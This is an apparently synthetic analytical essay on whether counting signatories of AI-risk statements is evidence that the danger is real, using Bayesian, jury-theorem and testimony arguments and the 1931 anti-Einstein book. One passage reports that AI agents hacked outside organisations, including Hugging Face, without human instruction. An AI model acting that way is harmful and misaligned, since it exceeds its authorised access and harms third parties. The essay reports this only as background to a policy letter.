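# Counting expert signatories as evidence about AI risk, and the comparison with past scientific controversies

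## The signed warnings about AI and the argument over counting names

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives and public figures have signed a series of short public statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Some statements have a few hundred signatories, and one has more than a hundred thousand. Campaigners and journalists cite the number of signatories, and their prizes and positions, as evidence that the danger is real. Critics answer that counting names cannot settle a question of fact, and that large groups of experts have agreed before and been wrong. Some opponents of the warnings have also collected signatures.

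Six statements supply most of the material for this dispute.

| Statement | Date | Signatories | Danger asserted or denied | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | over 30,000 | "profound risks" from AI that rivals humans | six-month halt to the largest training runs |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | over 350 at release | a risk of human extinction | treat the risk as a global priority |
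| BCS counter-letter | July 2023 | over 1,370 | denies an existential threat | British lead on professional standards |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | over 700 at launch, 134,015 later | none in the sentence people signed | prohibition until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,171 | AI progress could outrun human control | tools for slowing down, should the need arise |
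| Call for an oversight body | October 2026 | about 400 | more damaging hacking by AI systems | international body and isolation of risky models |

### The statements and the people who signed them

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not agree on this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The early list had about 1,100 prominent names, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Taylor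 (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave the total as more than 30,000. Anyone could sign through a web form. FLI checks entries by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review them. These checks can show that a signatory exists, but not that the person knows anything about AI.

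On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day. CAIS lists them as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The first group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The second includes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates, along with a US congressman and a professor of climate science. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) states that the signatories include people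 who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and that leaders from Meta had not signed.

Within weeks, BCS, the British professional body for computing, answered with a letter that begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The letter describes AI as a force for good if people get the critical decisions about it right, and proposes that Britain lead in setting professional and technical standards. BCS began inviting signatures on 7 June 2023, and more than 1,370 people had signed by the time it published the letter in July, among them the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Anne-Marie Imafidon, chief executive of Stemettes. The signatories came from universities, health, industry and professional bodies, and Taylor reported that most were based in the United Kingdom. BCS's *The future of AI* prints only a selection of names, those of people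 who consented to publication, so outsiders cannot check who the rest were.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed its call for a six-month pause with a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* says "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch on 22 October. Members of the public then added their names, and soon after the launch the Center for AI Safety newsletter reported more than 50,000. The statement's site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel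 petition by the group Ekō, and the counter on FLI's index of open letters has reached 134,015.

No other list on AI is so mixed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It also names a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am.

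*Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, came from inside the companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed it on 28 July 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The count later rose to 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) opens with the prospect that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement three years earlier.

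The October 2026 letter is the narrowest of the warnings. Over the preceding months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents hacked Hugging Face without human instruction, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had each reported that their models broke into outside organisations. According to Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), about 400 scientists from 34 countries responded by calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) gives the number as 420. In the meantime, the signatories want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks. Hinton and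 Bengio signed the letter, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not a sign of existential risk.

### What a signature commits a person to

The lists of names look alike, but the people on them signed different kinds of statement. The BCS letter opens with a factual claim. The single sentence on superintelligence is purely a request. Someone could sign it in good conscience while thinking disaster unlikely, if they believed that companies have no right to build such a system without public consent. The extinction statement lies in between. It presupposes some risk of extinction but doesn't estimate that risk or propose a specific measure against it. This helps explain how the heads of three competing AI companies could all sign it two months after another group had asked those companies to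 stop their largest training runs.

The October 2026 letter makes a claim about the past and a forecast. The claim is that AI models have broken into other organisations' systems. The companies themselves disclosed this, so a reader doesn't need 400 signatures to believe it. The forecast is that without immediate changes "future incidents will be far more damaging", and the signatories' judgement is part of the evidence for it. LeCun's published objection is about existential risk, and someone could agree with him about that and still favour a registry of incidents.

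Reporters often attribute more to a statement's signatories than its text contains. ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented *Pacing the Frontier* as a plea to slow development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Wildeford is right about the text, which concerns an option for later use. But the signatories differ. In the personal comments under the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

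The superintelligence statement produced a similar split at its launch. Russell, a signatory, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said in the same announcement that "experts want to ban it". A signature therefore shows that a person was willing to endorse the wording, but not how they interpreted it.

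The lists also can't be added together, because they overlap. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the October 2026 letter. Amodei, Schulman, the computer scientist Dawn Song and several others signed both the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*. Much of the apparent growth in prominent signatories comes from the same people signing again, sometimes after changing employers.

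### The counting argument

The inference from a list of prominent signatories to the probable truth of what they signed is the counting argument. People who use it rarely spell it out. Written in full, it has four premises:

1. Many prominent experts signed the statement.
2. Each signature reports a considered judgement of the signatory's own.
3. The signatories' expertise covers the claim in the statement.
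4. What many such experts agree on is probably true.

The first three premises describe the people on the list, and the fourth connects what they think to how the world is. All four are necessary. Premise 2 fails if the experts signed as a favour to a colleague, and premise 3 fails if they are experts on some other subject.

An expert knows much more than most people about a particular subject and can use that knowledge to answer new questions in it. Nobody is an expert in general. The claim that AI threatens human survival draws on several subjects, including designing neural networks, forecasting how fast they will improve and predicting how governments will respond. The requests in the statements involve still more subjects. For example, whether an international registry of incidents would work is partly a question about diplomacy.

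A credential is a public mark of standing in a field, such as a degree, post, prize or citation count. Lists of signatories display credentials because readers can check them more easily than expertise on the exact question, but a credential doesn't guarantee that expertise. The CAIS press release lists three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among the signatories: Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman. The statement's own page puts Hellman under "Other Notable Figures", since his prize was for cryptography. LeCun won the same award as Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, but he disagrees with them about the danger.

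Consensus means agreement among nearly all the experts on a question. Agreement among the people who signed a statement is much weaker, because people who sign a text agree with it more or less by definition. But Hardin's announcement cites the superintelligence statement and an opinion poll of Americans as evidence of a "growing global consensus". The Decoder took the same statement as a sign of how divided the field had become. The list of signatories doesn't show which description is right, because it contains only one side. Surveys are better suited to the question because they also reach people who would never have signed.

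### Two conclusions of different strength

People draw two conclusions from the four premises, and much of the quarrel comes from confusing them. The strong conclusion is that the danger is real, and the weak one is that it deserves serious study. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% will reject the first but may well accept the second, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a lot of research. The weak conclusion can also hold when the premises are only partly true. If only a third of the signatories have relevant knowledge, and some of those signed hastily, the remaining signatures could still justify studying the danger.

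Mark Beall, who signed the superintelligence statement, argued for something close to the weak form. He said that when AI researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, "prudence demands we listen". Someone could follow that advice and still disagree with the warnings. Aguirre made a more modest claim when he wrote that the pause letter's 30,000 signatures represented "widespread and rapidly growing concern", since this describes only what people felt. But he then went further than Beall, describing the risks as massive and the race as out of control.

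The CAIS press release leans towards the strong form. It describes the signatories as a "historic coalition of AI experts", joined by philosophers, physicists, pandemic scientists and others, "establishing" the risk of extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A coalition can certainly put a subject on the political agenda. But if "establishing" means proving, all four premises have to hold, and the climate and pandemic scientists on the list add little support for premise 3.

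Tegmark went further still, attributing to experts a policy position and not just a belief about danger. He said that 95% of Americans opposed such a race and that "experts want to ban it". The poll released with the statement found that 5% supported the current unregulated development and that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The 95% figure therefore seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo. Tegmark gave no figure for the experts and referred to them as a group, although only some had signed.

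Rashik Parmar, then chief executive of BCS, used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He said the counter-letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" that the story of AI ends with "evil robot overlords". The letter had 1,370 signatories, most of them in one country, while the technology industry employs millions of people. The counting argument cannot be sound as these two men used it, because it would have proved within a few years both that AI threatens humanity and that it does not.

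Some critics reject even the weak conclusion because they think talk of extinction draws limited attention away from harm that AI systems already do. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that the research institute DAIR responded to the extinction statement by repeating its view that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, answered that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. The linguist Emily Bender wrote more bluntly, in a post that Goudarzi quoted, that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", among which she listed data theft and energy use. Her charge challenges premise 2, because if she is right about the motive, the signatures of company leaders do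 not reflect a considered judgement about extinction. The charge is weaker against signatories with no product to sell, such as a retired professor.

### The argument from past error

Another reply is that although the signatories are sincere and well informed, their agreement about AI should count for little, because large groups of experts have been wrong before. This is the argument from past error, an objection to premise 4.

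The novelist Michael Crichton gave a much-quoted version of this argument in a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology about climate science and other public controversies, not AI. "The work of science has nothing whatever to do with consensus", he said, and he cited childbed fever, pellagra and continental drift as cases in which most of a profession had resisted an idea that turned out to be correct. Albert Einstein is supposed to have made a similar remark about a 1931 book by a hundred opponents of relativity, saying that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough.

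Einstein's point is that the number of people who sign a refutation has no bearing on whether it is good. A reader who can follow the refutation can therefore ignore the names, but most people who see a list of names under a warning about AI cannot check the reasoning and want to know what to believe in the meantime. Crichton's historical cases matter to these readers because they show that expert agreement can be wrong. But Premise 4 is only that such agreement is *probably* right, and a handful of failures, however famous, does not refute a claim about probability. Refuting it would require knowing how often experts have been right when they agreed, and whether the failures resemble the present case.

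Sceptics about AI risk sometimes also list technologies that earlier generations feared without good reason, such as lifts, cars and recorded sound. The alarm in those cases came mostly from the general public. They would count against premise 4 only if the people who knew most about each technology had raised the alarm.

The argument from past error also applies to both sides. If agreement among experts is weak evidence, then so are Parmar's 1,370 names, and so would be any future agreement among scientists that superintelligence was safe to build. FLI's signatories made such agreement one of their two conditions for lifting the prohibition they called for.

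## When an endorsement is evidence, and how much each further name adds

Premise 4 of the counting argument is that a claim is probably true if many relevant experts agree on it. An old objection is that relying on this premise is an appeal to authority, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy.

### When an appeal to authority is sound

The fallacy gets its Latin name from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), which describes several kinds of argument that people use to win assent or silence an opponent. In the *argumentum ad verecundiam*, or argument from modesty, a speaker cites people with a reputation for learning or rank, so that anyone who still disagrees looks insolent. Locke objected that reluctance to contradict a famous man does not show that he is right. In a harsher passage elsewhere, which Dellsén quotes in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Locke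 wrote that "the floating of other men's opinions in our brains" makes us no more knowledgeable, even when the opinions are true.

In his chapter on probability, Locke listed the number of witnesses, their integrity and their skill among the things that make a report credible. He meant reports of what people had seen, and he thought other people's opinions were a far more dangerous guide. A warning about AI contains both observation and opinion, since many signatories have watched AI systems being built and tested, but none of them has seen the disaster they warn of.

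Hardly anyone could live by Locke's stricter standard. People believe too many things, and the evidence is too extensive and specialised, for anyone to check it all. As the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) wrote in *Epistemic Dependence*, "intellect is too small and life too short". Most people who believe that the Earth is billions of years old have never examined a rock for evidence of its age. They are not foolish to believe it, so some appeals to authority must be reasonable.

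Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, offered a way to sort the good ones from the bad in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997). He treated an appeal to an expert as a provisional argument, which stands until someone asks a critical question that its user cannot answer. He proposed six:

- How credible is this person as an expert?
- Is the person an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
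- What exactly did the person assert, and does it imply the claim?
- Is the person trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the assertion rest on evidence?

The third question rules out many careless claims about signed statements. For example, someone who cites the extinction statement to show that AI will probably kill everyone cannot answer that question. The sixth is a problem for almost any short statement, because any evidence the signatories may have is outside the statement itself.

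Some philosophers doubt that even a careful appeal to experts is worth much. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi disputes the assumption that experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices, citing research in which experts judging under uncertainty did no better than novices, or even chance, and showed much the same cognitive biases. This is a serious worry about forecasts of what AI will do to the world. It applies much less to an engineer's account of what a particular model can already do, which does not require predicting the future.

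### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Walton's questions help with a single expert, but a newspaper reader who follows the AI debate faces experts who contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably trust one of two rivals without knowing enough to judge the subject itself. He listed five possible sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's;
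2. agreement from other experts on one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the rivals by people able to judge expertise, including the appraisals behind formal credentials;
4. evidence of interests and biases;
5. past track records.

Many steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. This limits what a novice can learn from the argument itself, but a novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections standing, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot judge any single answer. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of greater knowledge, since a well-coached witness has both.

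A signed statement doesn't let readers watch experts debate. It does show that the signatories agree, and it usually lists their credentials. Readers can look up the signatories' interests and track records for themselves, and Goldman thought that track records might be the best guide of all. But the counting argument rests mainly on agreement, so its strength depends largely on how much evidence agreement provides.

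### The value of one signature, and of five

A reader can use Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much an expert's signature should change their estimate. Suppose the reader starts with a 10% chance that advanced AI is a serious danger, and an expert then signs a warning. Suppose also that this expert would sign with probability 0.3 if the danger were serious and 0.1 if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 3. The reader multiplies the odds of serious danger by this ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so one signature makes the odds 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

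A second expert with the same habits, judging independently, multiplies the odds by 3 again. Five such experts in total multiply the odds by 243, which raises them to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If the other four copied the first, the probability stays at 25%.

| Signatures | All judged independently | All copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
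| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 25% |

These inputs are invented, and different ones give very different answers. A reader who starts at 1% reaches only 71% after five independent signatures. If an expert signs with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger is real, the signature has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of danger, however eminent the expert. A signature from someone who rarely signs can be much more informative. If that person signs with probability 0.05 when the danger is real and 0.005 when it is not, one signature raises the reader's probability from 10% to 53%.

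The calculation also gives absurd results for long lists. If each of the 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* counted as an independent expert with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would be more than 10⁵⁵⁰ to one. No list of names could justify that much confidence, so the assumption of independence must be badly wrong.

### Why copies add nothing

Goldman explained the failure with two examples. A guru has followers who believe whatever he believes, and a rumour passes through many people who have no access to the facts. A listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more about the world from the followers, and hearing the rumour a fourth time is no better than hearing it once. The algebra behind this is short. Write D for "the danger is serious", X for the first expert's signature and Y for the second's. The likelihood ratio for both signatures together is

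[P(X given D) ÷ P(X given not D)] × [P(Y given X and D) ÷ P(Y given X and not D)].

The first bracket is the value of the first signature, and the second bracket is what the second signature adds. If Y blindly signs whenever X does, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, so Y's signature adds no evidence. The bracket is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

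A further signature adds evidence if the new signatory is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first expert is right. Suppose a colleague would co-sign 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it were not. In the running example, the colleague's signature raises the reader's probability that the danger is serious from 25% to 31%, whereas an independent expert's signature would have raised it to 50%.

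Goldman describes two ways in which a second opinion can earn this extra weight. The second expert may have reached it by a separate route, such as a different experiment. Or the expert may have listened to the first one's reasons, thought of objections that the first had missed, and found answers to them. Signatories' comments sometimes show that they have weighed objections in this way. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google regards deliberate pacing as extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought a planned approach better than a panicked response to a crisis. Someone who states the objections to a statement so clearly has not just copied a colleague, but a name alone doesn't show whether the signatory considered any.

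The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that experts should count as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties, and a novice can be expected to know this. His point seems right for AI, where most researchers read the same papers and many have worked for the same few companies.

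However, agreement alone is not a sign of copying. Zach Barnett (2019) notes in *Belief Dependence* that if two people each answer a kind of yes-or-no question correctly five times in six, they must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. The definition of independence therefore includes the words "given the truth about a claim", so experts can agree often and still count as independent, provided that the truth alone explains their agreement.

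### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting large numbers of people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. He showed that the majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

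Adding voters can make a majority much more reliable. If each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote among three is right 65% of the time, and among 101 about 98%. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the truth, and the more times such a coin is tossed, the more likely the favoured side is to come up most often.

If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives the majority about a 2% chance of being right, and each added pair of voters lowers that chance. Condorcet's result therefore cannot help someone who does not know whether the experts are right more than half the time. People who make the argument from past error are in effect saying that on unprecedented questions the experts may be right less than half the time.

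A list of signatories also differs from a vote because it doesn't record who disagrees, and people stay off it for many reasons, including never having heard of it. In the running example, an expert signs with probability 0.3 when the danger is serious. Most experts would then be missing from the list, and anyone who counted them as votes against would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that the danger wasn't serious.

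Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that votes can be dependent even when the voters do not influence each other. A secret ballot stops one juror from swaying another, but if they all heard the same witness lie convincingly, most of them will vote for the wrong verdict. Shared concepts and methods also make votes dependent, as do shared conditions such as a noisy room.

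One way to repair the independence condition is to require it only once these common causes are fixed, so that, given what the witness said, one juror's mistake no longer makes another's more likely. But the other condition, that jurors are right more than half the time, then fails in trials where a convincing witness lies, even if it holds over all trials. Franz Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's conditions.

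Some invented figures show how far the theorem still holds when experts share evidence. Suppose the shared evidence is sound on 80% of questions, and each expert is right about those 70% of the time. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right only 30% of the time. A single expert is then right 62% of the time overall. A majority of a thousand experts is right about 80% of the time, and a majority of a million does no better, because it is still wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. Adding experts therefore improves accuracy only up to a limit set by the quality of the shared evidence.

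### The effective number of signatories

Statisticians have a simple formula for the same problem. When they average n estimates whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, the average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates. That smaller number, the effective number, is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The effective number equals n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1, because everyone then makes the same error. For 1,171 signatories and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1,171 ÷ 118, or about 10.

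| Correlation r | 10 names | 350 names | 1,171 names | 134,015 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 350 | 1,171 | 134,015 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 78 | 92 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ r, however long the list is. At a correlation of 0.1, the first ten names give more than half the effective number that 134,015 names would. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave the count for *Pacing the Frontier* as 1,324 on 2 August. At the same correlation, the 153 names above 1,171 would raise the effective number by less than 0.01.

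The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation for people who sign statements about AI. Measuring it would be hard because it is a correlation between their errors, and we can't identify those errors while we don't know how dangerous AI is. The correlation surely varies between pairs of signatories on the same list. Two members of one research team probably share more mistakes than a computer scientist and a retired general do, although the general may know much less about the subject.

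The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so a reader cannot put ten effective names back into the Bayesian example. A better way is to add the possibility of a shared mistake to that example directly. Suppose that if the danger is not serious, there is still a one in ten chance that misleading evidence common to the whole field makes experts as ready to sign as they would be if the danger were serious. The likelihood ratio for the whole list can then never exceed 10, so a reader who began at 10% cannot get beyond 53%, however many independent-minded experts sign. To go higher, that reader needs a reason to think a shared mistake less likely, such as agreement from people who work with different evidence.

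### Whether followers count: Goldman, Coady and Lackey

Goldman concluded from his algebra that when experts disagree, the smaller camp may deserve more trust if its members are more reliable and more independent. He thought, for example, that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them. He also held that once a reader has taken a leader's opinion into account, the opinions of people who depend wholly on that leader should not move the reader "even a little".

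David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) called this the non-independence principle and rejected it. Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, illustrates his reasoning with a weather forecaster. If many sensible people believe her prediction of a cold day because they know that her earlier predictions came true, their belief gives a stranger a reason to trust her too, because they are good judges of forecasters even if they know nothing about the weather. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Andrew Alexandra (2014) describes how Coady applied the idea to climate change, and finds the argument persuasive. Coady argues that even if most climate scientists took their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to believe,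 so the size of the majority still counts in favour of its view.

Coady's argument is persuasive up to a point, and a small calculation shows how far it holds. Suppose a reader thinks a leading expert is equally likely to be a good judge of AI or a poor one who does no better than guessing. A good judge signs with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it is not, while a poor judge signs half the time either way. The leader's signature raises the reader's estimate of the probability of serious danger from 10% to 21%. Suppose a colleague who has never studied the danger then signs because the leader did. The colleague follows a good judge 90% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. This second signature raises the estimate to 31%, so Coady is right that a follower can add something.

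More followers of this kind push the figure higher, but never above 50%, which is where the leader's signature alone would put it for a reader who was certain that the leader was a good judge. Followers can provide evidence that the leader is a good judge, but not evidence about AI that the leader lacks. Even their evidence about the leader depends on their being less ready to follow a worse judge, and Goldman's guru-worshippers would be just as ready. Goldman's formula still holds, because a follower who chooses leaders well is more likely to co-sign when the leader is right, and so is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady's objection does count against treating everyone who defers as a mere copy.

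Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, went further in 2013. Barnett sets out her argument with an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer, or at least considered whether Beth was reliable, an onlooker learns something new from his agreement. If he copied it blindly, Lackey says, his answer is worthless because he is being irrational, so we don't need a special rule about dependence. She concludes that dependent opinions generally do add support, as long as they come from rational people.

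A second person's agreement adds evidence if they checked the first person's answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad would catch and correct half of her mistakes. An onlooker should be 83% confident in Beth's answer alone, and 91% confident once Chad has checked it and agreed. A signatory's name adds evidence in the same way if they read the draft critically and would have refused to sign a bad one.

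Barnett thinks Lackey is nevertheless wrong to drop the rule, and he gives a counterexample about sexing chickens. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, and one woman, Dawn, judges it from head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies the strut method. The millions say a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because there are really only two pieces of evidence, the strut and the head movements. Yet none of the millions is irrational, none of them copied anyone, and they may never have met.

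Barnett proposes that one opinion wholly depends on another if a well-informed onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the other. Such an opinion adds nothing, whatever the reason for the match. The same applies to people who follow a group. If Dawn always adopts the majority view of three friends who work separately, she may be the most reliable of the four, but anyone who already knows the friends' answers learns nothing from hers. This test suits signed statements better than a rule about copying does. Researchers at rival laboratories may never have spoken to each other, but if they extend the same published trend in the same way, they are in nearly the same position as the people who watch the strut.

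A reader should therefore want experts to keep their colleagues' opinions out of their answers, even though each expert might be more accurate by letting them in. Dellsén resolves this tension by separating what experts believe, all things considered, from what they put forward as experts. A doctor who gives a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and tests suggest to her. Other things being equal, agreement among experts who work this way is a better guide to the truth. A signature doesn't show whether the signer was reporting an overall belief or a judgment as an expert, and someone who signed partly because Hinton had would not have been dishonest.

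### When arguments replace authority

All these calculations are for a reader who cannot judge the reasons behind a warning. Some writers on probability hold that a reader who can judge them should pay almost no attention to the names. Their term is that good arguments "screen off" authority. A smoke alarm is evidence of a fire in the kitchen, but it adds nothing for someone who is standing in the kitchen and looking at the flames. In the same way, the state of the world produces evidence, and the evidence persuades experts. A reader who has all the evidence can skip the last step. In symbols,

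P(D given the argument and the expert's opinion) = P(D given the argument).

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. Once a reader has checked every line of a proof, it hardly matters whether a professor or a schoolchild wrote it. Einstein's supposed remark about the hundred authors rests on the same idea.

The equation holds only if the reader has everything that persuaded the expert and can weigh it as well as the expert can. Outside mathematics, neither condition is common. Experts often publish only a fraction of what convinced them, and some steps in their arguments may rest on a feel for the subject built over decades. They are also more likely to know of evidence against a claim, so their continued belief in it is evidence beyond the published argument. On a subject like the climate, where the relevant observations are numerous and scattered, a lay reader who tries to weigh them all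 may do worse than one who chooses carefully whom to trust.

Readers can also be wrong about their own competence. The Slate Star Codex essay *Getting Eulered* takes its title from a doubtful story in which the mathematician Leonhard Euler silenced the philosopher Denis Diderot with a nonsensical algebraic proof that God exists. The essay points out that some mistakes are impossible to find without mathematics, so a reader who guards against such tricks by dismissing any mathematics they cannot follow will sometimes reject the correct argument. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to try to settle a dispute between experts by judging the issue for themselves.

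In practice the screening is usually partial. Someone who has studied the arguments about AI and arrived at 40% might still give an expert's signature a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 3, because the expert may know something the arguments left out. That signature would move the reader to 44%. An outsider can also judge some parts of the case better than others. Many people have experience relevant to whether competition pushes companies to cut corners, but few have experience relevant to how training shapes a neural network's behaviour. A person who has read only the one-sentence extinction statement has no argument to assess, and must either look for the signatories' reasons elsewhere or rely on their names.

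## What a list of names leaves out

A list of names omits the number of people who could have signed, which organisers of signed statements seldom publish. Fifty signatures from a profession of sixty people mean near unanimity, but in a profession of a million, a patient organiser could collect fifty signatures for almost anything. Scientists were signing lists long before the AI statements, and four of the older lists show how much the meaning of a signature count depends on this missing denominator.

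### *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein*

In 1931 a Leipzig publisher brought out *Hundert Autoren gegen Einstein* (A Hundred Authors Against Einstein), an attack on the theory of relativity. The physicist Manfred Cuntz (2020), in *100 Authors against Einstein*, counted 121 named opponents, of whom only 28 had contributed a text, in some cases a single paragraph. The editors quoted earlier publications by 19 others and only listed the rest, including some who had stopped opposing relativity. The book doesn't show the scientific establishment lining up against a lone genius, though people who make the argument from past error sometimes cite it as an example.

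Hubert Goenner, a German physicist and historian, examined the book's contributors in a 1993 study, *The Reaction to Relativity Theory in Germany III*. He found one physicist, Karl Strehl, and three mathematicians, including Emanuel Lasker, the former world chess champion. More than half of the contributors were substantially older than Einstein, who was 52 when the book appeared, and only two were substantially younger. Goenner concluded that the protest came from university-educated people who had not learned enough physics to know what to make of relativity, not from within physics.

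Their objections support his point. Cuntz counted 22 contributions that rejected the idea of space-time, 15 that rejected the constant speed of light, and six that relied mostly or entirely on philosophy, religion or quibbles about words. Strehl, the one physicist, wrote that Einstein's frame of reference was "not my taste". Arvid Reuterdahl, an engineer from Minnesota, called space-time a mistake and also claimed to have used the term in two earlier talks.

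Most theoretical physicists had accepted special relativity by 1911, twenty years before *100 Authors Against Einstein* appeared. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1931) called the book "a magnificent collection of naive errors" in his review, *One hundred against Einstein*. Albert von Brunn (1931), in his *Review of "100 authors against Einstein"*, was glad that informed supporters of relativity had stopped attempts to let popular opinion decide between theories.

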